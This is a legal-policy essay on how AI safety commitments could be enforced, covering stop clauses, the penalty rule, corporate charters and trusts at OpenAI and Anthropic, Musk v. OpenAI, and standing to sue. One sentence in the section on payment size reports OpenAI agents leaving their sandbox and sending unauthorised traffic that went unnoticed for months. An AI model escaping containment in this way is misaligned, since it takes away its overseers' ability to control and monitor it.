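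Even a supervisor with strong legal powers might not use them. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that someone can review them.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes an earlier scheme that relies less on a supervisor's judgement. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any model fails. A judge could enforce that more easily, because the only question would be whether a model had failed. But the scheme would miss any danger that the tests weren't designed to find. Competition law may also restrict such agreements between rivals.

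Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer might escape a stop by withdrawing, restructuring or moving the work abroad. Careful drafting would make this harder. The contract could require a notice period for withdrawal that is longer than a typical training run, keep the duties in force for any model already in training, and make the developer pass its duties on to affiliates and to anyone who buys the business. None of these clauses would hold back a developer willing to breach the contract and pay damages.

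### How large would the payment have to be?

A clause letting outside evaluators stop a developer could satisfy the basic rules of contract law. If several developers sign, each one's promise is consideration for the others'. Judges are used to contracts that depend on an outsider's professional opinion. Many construction contracts, for example, make payment depend on an independent engineer's certificate, and American courts generally enforce those terms unless the engineer acted dishonestly or in bad faith. It would be harder to make a developer obey the clause when a breach would be very profitable.

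Suppose a developer would gain G by ignoring an evaluator's order to stop. The contract requires it to pay B if someone proves the breach, and the chance of proving it is p. The developer would pay pB on average, so B must be greater than G/p to make the breach unprofitable. If a few months' lead over a competitor is worth $5 billion and the chance of proof is 50%, B must exceed $10 billion. If there is also only a 50% chance that a court would uphold the payment, B must exceed $20 billion.

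This calculation leaves out the developer's reputation and the employees who might resign in protest, so a smaller sum might be enough. It also assumes that the developer keeps what it gained. If a judge could stop the release within days, G would shrink and the payment could shrink with it.

Embedded evaluators could reduce the required payment by making breaches easier to prove. If they raised p from 50% to 90%, the minimum payment would fall from $10 billion to about $5.6 billion. How much they help depends on which action the contract prohibits. Everyone can see a public release, so the parties could only dispute whether the model was over the threshold. A secret training run is much harder to detect without someone inside the company or its cloud provider. Agents that leave their sandbox may be even harder to detect. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in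 May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

### The rule against penalties

The largest frontier developers could probably afford to pay $10 billion, but a court might well refuse to make them. American courts enforce a sum fixed in the contract in advance if it is an estimate of the claimant's loss (liquidated damages), but not if it is meant to punish a breach or frighten the other side into keeping the contract (a penalty).

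In California, a clause in a contract between businesses that fixes the damages for a breach is valid unless the party resisting payment shows that it was unreasonable when they signed. The state's Supreme Court explained in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that the sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have anticipated. An evaluation firm that stood to lose a $5 million fee could not have anticipated losing $10 billion. The formula above would weaken the firm's case because it bases the payment on the developer's gain and the odds of getting caught, while the court would look at the firm's loss. A written record of that calculation from the negotiations would probably be the developer's best evidence. Without the clause, the firm would have to prove its actual loss, which may be close to nothing.

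The public could easily lose more than $10 billion from a dangerous model, but the public isn't a party to the contract. A better claimant might be another developer that had obeyed the same rules. If four developers held back their models and a fifth did not, each of the four might lose $2 billion in sales, and an $8 billion payment divided among them would look like a fair estimate of their losses. They would also have a strong reason to sue, unlike an evaluator that wants to keep its access. However, competition authorities would look closely at an agreement under which competitors compensate each other for lost sales.

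English law is more flexible. Since 2015 English courts have asked whether the payment is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that interest can go beyond compensation. In *ParkingEye v Beavis*, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had suffered no direct loss, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other drivers. A non-profit evaluator could argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing a catastrophe. A judge might accept that and still find $10 billion excessive. The parties could choose English law for their contract, but a California court might not apply it if the result conflicted with a fundamental policy of the state.

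### Escrow, conditional funding and arbitration

The developer could put the money in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it and hands it over when an agreed event occurs. This solves the problem of collecting the money, and the developer would have to argue for its return. Escrow doesn't avoid the penalty rule, because courts can also treat the loss of a deposit as a penalty. It is also expensive. If the developer could earn five percentage points more by investing $10 billion elsewhere, the escrow would cost $500 million a year, even if the developer never broke a promise. A $1 billion escrow would cost a tenth as much, but if a breach had a 50% chance of being proved, it would deter only breaches worth less than $500 million to the developer.

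Conditional funding has a better chance of surviving in court. An investor could promise a $10 billion instalment only if the evaluators confirm that the developer has obeyed every stop. A developer that disobeys has failed to meet a condition for receiving new money, rather than paid a penalty. In *Cavendish v Makdessi*, which the UK Supreme Court decided together with the parking case, the court upheld a clause under which the seller of an advertising business lost his right to tens of millions of dollars in later instalments because he had broken a promise not to compete.

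California courts look at the practical effect of such a condition. In *Ridgley*, a lender charged six months' interest for early repayment but waived the charge for borrowers who had made every payment on time. The lender presented the waiver as a reward for punctuality, but the court struck down the charge as a penalty for paying late. A condition on an investor's instalment would be less likely to be struck down if the instalment paid for new shares at a fair price than if the developer had already earned the money. The condition also works only while the developer needs the investor's money.

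Arbitration would make a large payment more likely to be upheld, because courts in California and elsewhere in the United States rarely overturn an arbitrator's award for a legal mistake. But the arbitrator would still have to apply the law the parties chose, including its rule on penalties, and a court can refuse to enforce an award that violates a clear public policy. The bigger advantage is probably speed, if the contract names the arbitrators in advance and gives them a week to rule on a stop.

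### The Windfall Clause

Another way around the penalty rule is to make the payment depend on success rather than on a breach. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI developers commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits, for example those above 1% of the world's economic output (now more than $1 trillion a year). The developer would owe the money because it had made those profits, so a court would have no reason to treat the payment as damages.

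"The Windfall Clause" concludes that, under the law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, directors probably can promise to share a fortune their company is unlikely to make. Courts there have allowed reasonable corporate gifts that plausibly benefit the company, and such a promise costs little when the company makes it but can earn goodwill with employees and the public. Directors could use the same defense for a clause that lets outside evaluators stop a developer, if they signed it before anyone knew which developer would have to stop. The defense would be weaker, though, because a stop could cost the company money as soon as next year.

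The Windfall Clause has some of the same enforcement problems as a stop clause. A promise to give money away needs consideration, and a company could try to move its profits to an affiliate that hadn't signed. But the Windfall Clause's trigger is easier to apply, because accountants can measure profits much more reliably than evaluators can judge whether a model is dangerous.

A stop clause could require a developer to pay a share of the profits from any model it releases in defiance of a stop. Then nobody would have to estimate the developer's gain in advance. But a share of the profits can't deter a breach if the developer might escape detection. Even if the contract took 100% of the profits, a developer with a one-half chance of escaping detection would keep half of them on average. The clause would therefore work best against public releases, where a breach is easy to see. A court might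 also object that the clause bases the payment on the developer's gain instead of anyone's loss.

### The Bangladesh Accord

The closest precedent for a binding private safety agreement is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year agreement between clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. They signed it within weeks of the April 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories.

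The Accord had several of the features that Rosenbacke and colleagues want. The brands paid into a common fund according to how much they bought from Bangladesh. Independent engineers inspected the factories, published their findings and set deadlines for repairs. If a factory refused to make the repairs, the brands had to stop buying from it. If it closed for repairs, the brands had to require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months, so the workers had less reason to fear an inspection.

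The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and enforce an award in the brand's home courts under a treaty, the New York Convention. In 2016 they brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that two brands, whose names remained confidential, had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. In 2017 the arbitrators rejected the brands' argument that the claims were inadmissible, and both brands then settled. Without the arbitration clause, the unions would have had little leverage over either company. One of the brands agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

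When the first agreement expired in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the original inspections, by the Accord's own count. That is impressive for a private agreement, although many factories missed their deadlines. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the threat of arbitration, because other brands were running a separate safety programme at the same time, the government was also inspecting factories, and factory owners had seen what happened at Rana Plaza.

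The Accord differs from an AI stop clause in two important ways. First, its first arbitration took more than a year to reach a settlement. That delay is tolerable in a dispute over fire doors, but too long if a model is due out next month. Second, the Accord mainly used the brands' buying power against other companies' factories. A brand could move its orders elsewhere and keep selling clothes, while an AI developer that signs a stop clause has to halt its own most valuable project. Cloud providers and large customers are in a position more like the brands', because they could agree to stop dealing with any developer that defied its supervisors.

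The Accord also depended on the country where it operated. In 2018, Bangladesh's High Court ordered its Dhaka office to close. After long negotiations, a local council that included factory owners as well as brands and unions took over the inspections in 2020. A government might respond in the same way if AI evaluators used a contract to stop a model it wanted.

### The New York clearing house

Banks in New York founded their clearing house in 1853 to settle the cheques drawn on one another in one place each day. It gradually came to supervise its members. During financial panics it issued loan certificates, which members could use in place of cash to pay one another. All the members shared the losses if a borrower failed to repay, so each bank had a direct financial reason to want the others examined. Expulsion, the heaviest sanction for failing an inspection, was a serious threat because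 the expelled bank lost access to daily settlement and everyone knew why.

The panic of October 1907 showed the strength and the limits of this system. The clearing house examined Mercantile National Bank, a member, and made its president and directors resign in return for support. That is more power than any AI evaluator has today. But the worst runs then hit the trust companies, which did much of the same business as banks and mostly weren't members. A few years earlier, the clearing house had required trust companies that used its services to keep larger cash reserves, and most had stopped using it instead of complying. When depositors panicked, the trust companies had thin reserves and no automatic claim on the clearing house's help. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, partly in response to the panic.

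AI developers have weaker reasons to supervise one another than the banks did. A disaster at one company might bring stricter regulation for all of them, but they have not agreed to share its losses. Expulsion from a safety agreement would also harm a developer much less, because it could keep training and selling models. Expulsion would be a comparable threat only if the cloud providers refused to supply computing power to a developer that had left, which would lose those providers very large contracts.

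## Do charters, boards and charitable trusts bind the company?

A developer can also bind itself through its own structure. Its charter, the founding document that sets out its purpose and powers, can require directors to put safety before profit, or let a nonprofit or a trust choose those directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted such arrangements. These rules cover every decision the directors make, so nobody has to renegotiate them with each customer or evaluator. But if the directors ignore the rules, very few people have the legal right to enforce them.

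### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and so is OpenAI's main business. Delaware, where both are incorporated, requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

This duty leaves directors a lot of room. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors satisfy it if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not decide something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict. In the case of the developer that released a model before an outside firm had tested it, a shareholder who sued would almost certainly lose if the directors had read a report on the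 risks, discussed the competitor's launch and then approved the release. Directors who get the balance badly wrong will usually pay nothing. Without a conflict of interest, the failure doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so, and Delaware companies can shield their directors from damages for most other breaches.

Customers and the general public cannot sue over the balance, because directors owe them no duty under it. Shareholders can sue, but section 367 of the code requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them when they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

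The earlier text, in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. The current text covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action", so a shareholder can't avoid the threshold by suing in her own name. According to Open Casebook, Delaware sets no minimum holding for derivative suits against ordinary corporations. A small shareholder can therefore enforce directors' usual duties more easily than the extra duty meant to protect the public.

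At OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion, a 2% holding is worth about $17 billion. Only the nonprofit, Microsoft and a few of the largest investors are likely to own that much, and most of them bought their shares to make money. After a stock-market listing, $2 million of shares would be enough to bring a derivative suit. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at almost $2 trillion, so $2 million is roughly one-millionth of the company, which a foundation or a group of worried employees could afford. They would have to plan ahead, though, because they must generally have owned shares when the directors made the decision they are challenging.

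A shareholder also needs to know what the directors did. A public benefit corporation must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, and the board chooses the standards for measuring progress.

Companies can also give up public benefit corporation status. xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024. In Delaware, the board and holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a public purpose from the charter, as they can change most other terms. A public purpose is harder to remove if someone who wouldn't profit from its removal has to consent.

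### OpenAI's nonprofit and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital and moved its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property there. The nonprofit's board kept legal control.

The board used that control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him resigned. Nobody had shown that the board lacked the legal power to dismiss him, but keeping him out risked losing most of the company's staff.

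In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, began reviewing the plan, and critics petitioned Bonta to intervene. OpenAI (2025) told him in a letter that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". By then it had agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors.

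The attorneys general of California and Delaware both set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's recapitalization. California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Jennings obtained.

| Kind of term | What OpenAI agreed to | State |
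|---|---|---|
| Safety | On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Both |
| Safety | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Both |
| Safety | The committee's chair stays off the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and see its information | Both |
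| Safety | A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters | California |
| Safety | OpenAI continues measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | California |
| Notice | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material loss of its Class N rights or a move out of California | California |
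| Notice | Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | California |
| Notice | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance | Delaware |
| Notice | Public reports on the mission at least once a year | California |
| Enforcement | Meetings with senior staff every quarter and with a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year | California |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review changes that require 21 days' notice | California |
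| Enforcement | A San Francisco court decides disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone | California |

Unlike most public safety promises, the California memorandum was signed by both sides and gave OpenAI something in return, the attorney general's agreement not to object to the restructuring. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had ordered it to hold back, the attorney general could go to court without showing that the model had injured anyone. OpenAI might argue that many of the clauses, which the document calls "representations", only describe its plans. That argument looks weak, because the words "It is therefore agreed" introduce the clauses.

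The rule that directors may consider only the mission is also stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. The rule arguably falls outside section 367, which covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty, so a shareholder with a small stake might be able to enforce it. I know of no ruling on that point.

The directors can still defend a risky release by arguing that it serves the mission, for example because a less careful competitor would otherwise lead the field. The memorandum authorizes the committee to halt a model but does not require it to do so, or to tell the attorney general when it sees a danger. It also sets no penalty for a breach. The 21 days give Bonta time to study a change and seek a court order, but he has no veto. The nonprofit's board can also give up its Class N shares. The memorandum would then no longer guarantee the nonprofit's power to appoint the corporation's directors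 or block a change of mission, although the safety terms in the table do not depend on those shares.

Critics of the deal worry most about whether the nonprofit is independent. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, had to be from outside the corporation's board. The rest could sit on both boards. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The events of 2023 are some evidence that it tried, though the outcome supports his wider point. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, took a more favourable view. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still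 contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### Why attorneys general enforce charitable purposes

Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta could bargain over OpenAI's structure because its parent is a charity. A private trust has named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse the money. A charitable trust benefits the public or a large part of it, so no individual has an obvious personal claim, and the attorney general acts for everyone. Jennings's office describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Limiting who can sue also protects charities from lawsuits by people who simply dislike their work.

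The two officials have claimed that this role covers the safety of OpenAI's products. MLex reported that in September 2025, after the deaths of young people who had used chatbots, they wrote to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce that requirement. Neither state was among the eight that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety in October 2026.

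An attorney general may lack the staff to pursue a charity, or may have other priorities. California's memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state, and an elected official would hesitate to put them at risk. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court recognised some of the practical problems and allowed trustees, and others with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust, to sue as well.

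Donors have gained a similar right more gradually. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation sue over its gift to the University of California, Los Angeles. The foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, and alleged that the university had not appointed anyone who met the gift's conditions. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law, did not let donors sue merely because they had created a trust, but the third edition, published in 2012, allows them to.

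The donor must first have created a trust. A gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, can do this, but an unconditional gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI depended on this distinction.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He claimed that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He had no signed gift agreement. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said this was "just a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake", according to Fortune (2025).

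Musk's evidence came mainly from emails and from OpenAI's founding documents, which said that the organisation would not be run for anyone's private gain. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out much of the correspondence. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit structure, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Two months later Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit company within three months, "then it was a lie".

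OpenAI also had a substantial case. Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. At trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came without conditions and that the company needed a commercial structure to compete with Google DeepMind.

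Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, claiming mainly that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust. He also claimed unjust enrichment, which requires a person to give back a benefit that it would be unfair to keep, even without a contract. He accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach. Reports of the sum he wanted varied; The Decoder (2026) put it at $134 billion. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* adds that he asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status.

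In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She wrote that whether Musk's gifts had created a trust "remains a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*), which was not enough for an order before trial. But according to Local News Matters, she accepted that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", and she offered an early trial on that claim. OpenAI completed its restructuring before the trial began.

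In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had the right to sue, both because he was the donor who had allegedly created the trust and because he had a special interest in it. OpenAI had argued that he lost any such right by giving through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. Donor-advised funds are charitable accounts whose managers legally own the money but take the donor's advice on where to send it. She rejected the argument because Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She wrote that ruling otherwise would have prevented enforcement of many charitable trusts. She left the question of whether he had attached his two conditions for trial.

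The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known about the alleged wrong before its cut-off date. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives those dates as August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, but in September 2020 Musk had publicly written that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

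The verdict form required jurors to stop considering a claim once they found it had been filed too late, so they never decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke the trust's terms, whether Microsoft helped it do so, or whether anyone was unjustly enriched. No court decided what the remedy for such a breach of trust should be. The ruling that a donor like Musk can sue still stands, but other courts don't have to follow it.

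Musk promised to appeal. Because other parts of the case were unfinished, he asked Gonzalez Rogers on 19 May for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost. By August she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). xAI did file an appeal over the summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

Musk and xAI's remaining claims are mostly about competition. They allege that OpenAI discouraged its investors from funding competitors, and that its exclusive arrangements with Microsoft for technology and computing power shut out companies such as xAI. Winning on these antitrust claims would not establish that OpenAI broke a promise to remain a nonprofit. In June, Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about the claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before deciding. In July she appointed a mediator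 to try to settle the whole dispute. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business.

A future donor could avoid some of Musk's difficulties with a written agreement that states the purpose of the gift, gives the donor a right to sue and redirects the money to another charity if the developer breaks the conditions. Time limits would still be a problem when a company changes gradually. Musk argued that OpenAI drifted from its mission and that he did not understand how far until 2023. A donor who sues after the first small step may have a weak case, but waiting for clear evidence may mean missing the deadline. California's attorney general has longer than a donor to sue over a breach of charitable trust, generally ten years.

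Enforcement by donors also depends on their motives. Musk owns a direct competitor of OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called his suit an attempt to sabotage the company. A donor with a competing business has the money and determination to bring such a case, but may care more about slowing the other company down than about making it safer.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no charitable parent but created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose terms it described in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it could elect was to rise in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

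Anthropic's trust has only indirect power over safety. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release itself, but Anthropic's trustees would have to replace directors and hope that the new board stopped it. That could take too long if the model is due out next week. Still, directors who know that the trustees can remove them have a reason to listen to the trustees beforehand.

Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and Anthropic's board can agree on most amendments to the trust. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not give a figure but said the required majority would increase as the trust gained power. It defended this override as a safeguard for an experimental structure that might go wrong. But shareholders could also use the override when the trust is working as intended. If directors chosen by the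 trustees held back a model worth tens of billions of dollars, shareholders would have a strong common reason to do so.

If Anthropic's board refused to seat a director whom the trustees had elected, the trustees could probably get a quick ruling from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has a special procedure for disputes over who belongs on a board. Enforcing the trust is much harder if the trustees themselves neglect their duties. Anthropic set it up as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries who can sue. It isn't a charitable trust, so an attorney general would have a less obvious role than at OpenAI.

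Anthropic gave the power to enforce its trust to the company itself and to groups of shareholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees are supposed to restrain the company's management and its largest investors, who therefore have little reason to complain if the trustees do nothing. Since the November listing, a shareholder with $2 million in shares can sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its public purpose, but that stake doesn't give them a right to sue the trustees.

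## Which affected people have standing to sue?

Most people an unsafe model could injure own no shares in the company that built it and have no contract with it about safety. If they want to hold the developer to a promise it made to someone else, they face two barriers. The first is privity, because they aren't parties to the contract. The second is standing, because a U.S. federal court hears only claimants who have a real injury of their own. A patient injured when a model helps to shut down a hospital can easily show standing, but usually can't enforce the developer's contract with someone else. An outsider with an express right to enforce a testing contract doesn't need privity, but may lack standing if nothing has gone wrong yet.

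### The right to enforce someone else's contract

American courts make an exception to privity for some third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders who would gain if the parties kept their promises. Under section 302 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an outsider is an "intended" beneficiary if she meets two conditions. Letting her enforce the promise must carry out the parties' intention, and the person to whom the promise was made must either owe her a debt that the promise would pay or have meant to give her the benefit. Anyone else who would gain is an "incidental" beneficiary and can't sue.

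Suppose a non-profit evaluator requires a developer to promise not to release a model before the tests are finished. The evaluator exists to protect the public, so a member of the public could plausibly argue that it meant the promise to benefit her. She would find it much harder to argue that the two organisations intended to let hundreds of millions of people sue.

In California, an outsider to a contract must meet three conditions to sue under it. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2019), in *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, required the outsider to show that she is likely to benefit from the contract and that benefiting her was "a motivating purpose" of the parties. The third condition, as the law firm Severson & Werson summarises it, is that letting her sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. In that case, an employee who said she was owed wages sued the payroll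 company her employer had hired. She lost because benefiting employees "is ordinarily not a motivating purpose" of a payroll contract, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Payroll company protected from liability to its client's employees* (2019). An AI developer could similarly argue that it hired a testing firm to manage its own risks, and that any benefit to the public was a side effect.

Proving the right purpose isn't always enough. When the Raiders football team moved to Las Vegas, the city of Oakland sued under the National Football League's relocation policy. Severson & Werson note that the city benefited from the policy and that benefiting host cities was one of its purposes. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Should Contracts Abjure Any Unstated Motivating Purposes?* (2022) reports that Oakland still lost its appeal because it failed the third condition. Outsiders who tried to enforce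 the rules of an AI certification body would probably have the same problem, because the body's members write rules to govern one another and don't expect outsiders to sue over them.

The public can rarely enforce promises made to a government either. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), residents of East Los Angeles sued companies that had taken federal money to train and hire local people and had allegedly failed to do so. The California Supreme Court held that the residents were only incidental beneficiaries, because the jobs were a means of carrying out a public programme, not a gift to the residents, and the contracts did not make the companies liable to them. The textbook chapter *14.3 Third-Party Beneficiaries* gives this as the general rule for government contracts. If the Defense Department made outside testing a condition of buying a model, it could enforce the condition, but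 the public almost certainly could not.

The parties can also decide in the contract whether outsiders may enforce it. Section 302 applies "unless otherwise agreed", and commercial contracts often state that only the signatories have rights under them. An outsider who does have rights has no greater rights than the party that obtained the promise. If the developer could defeat the testing firm's claim by proving fraud, it could use the same defence against the beneficiary, according to another textbook chapter, *Third-Party Beneficiaries*. The signatories can usually change or cancel the promise until the beneficiary has sued on it, relied on it to her detriment, or agreed to it at a signatory's request.

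English law is more generous to outsiders. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract says so. She can also enforce a term that purports to benefit her, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend her to enforce it. The contract must identify her by name, class or description, but a class such as "people injured by a model released in breach of this clause" would be enough, even if nobody knows who its members are when the parties sign. In California the claimant must prove a motivating purpose, whereas in England the company must show that the parties did not want her to sue. In practice, English commercial lawyers exclude the Act so routinely that the difference seldom matters. *Contract in Favour of a Third Party*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, compares the French, German, Italian and Scots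 versions of the doctrine.

### What a federal court requires

The U.S. Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court set out three requirements for standing. The claimant's injury must be concrete, personal to her, and either actual or imminent. It must be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. The claimants were conservation groups who objected that American-funded projects abroad threatened endangered species. Two members had visited the animals' habitats and hoped to return, but they had no definite plans to do so, so the court held that no injury was imminent.

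*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made it harder to sue over future harm. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups argued that the government would probably intercept their calls to foreign contacts, and that they were already spending money to avoid this. The court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. Some cases accept a "substantial risk" of harm instead, but that is still hard to prove.

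In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages only to the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses, because the other alerts had stayed in the agency's files and hurt nobody. A risk of future harm can justify an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial, but it does not by itself justify damages. The court also held that breaking a statute isn't an injury in itself, so Congress cannot give everyone standing by passing a law.

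Tamlyn Hunt, a policy lawyer in Hawaii, lost under these rules when he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had adequate safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he wasn't comfortable leaving such decisions to a president and Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's reasoning in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) would apply to most claims about future AI risk. The judge found Hunt's predictions that AI "could" disrupt jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture too speculative. The harms would affect him no differently from other residents, and his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI also wouldn't have solved the problem, because other companies could keep offering similar systems in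 Hawaii.

The judge let Hunt amend his complaint, and he did so the following month, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Suing all the other companies might have answered the point about them, but Hunt would still have needed to show an imminent injury. A federal judge in California was blunter in 2024, telling claimants who warned of AI's risks to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

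The test works poorly for catastrophic risk, even when the danger is real. Suppose releasing a model raises every American's chance of dying in the next year by one in a million. On average, about 340 people would die, but no one could show that they were likely to be among them. Experts would dispute the estimate, and the harm might depend on whether an unknown criminal decided to misuse the model. After the deaths, the victims' families could easily prove an injury, but a court order against the release would come too late.

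Courts have occasionally accepted a statistical risk of harm as grounds for standing. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Experts had calculated that the extra radiation would give skin cancer to between two and four of the group's nearly 500,000 members. A large membership organisation could try the same argument about AI, but nobody has as reliable an estimate of the chance that a particular model will help someone start a pandemic. The Supreme Court has also become stricter about standing since then.

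Businesses can also fail the standing test. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by two news outlets, Raw Story and AlterNet, over OpenAI's use of their articles to train ChatGPT. They had not alleged an adequate injury, according to *No Harm, No Standing (For Now)* (Copeland, 2024). Raw Story (2025) later asked the court to reconsider, pointing out that every other group of claimants in the combined litigation had survived challenges to their standing on such claims.

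### State courts

Contract, negligence and most consumer claims arise under state law, so claimants can usually bring them in state courts, which don't have to apply the federal test for standing. Hunt argued that Hawaii's courts would have accepted his expertise and long involvement in the issue as grounds for standing. The federal judge replied only that the federal test is stricter.

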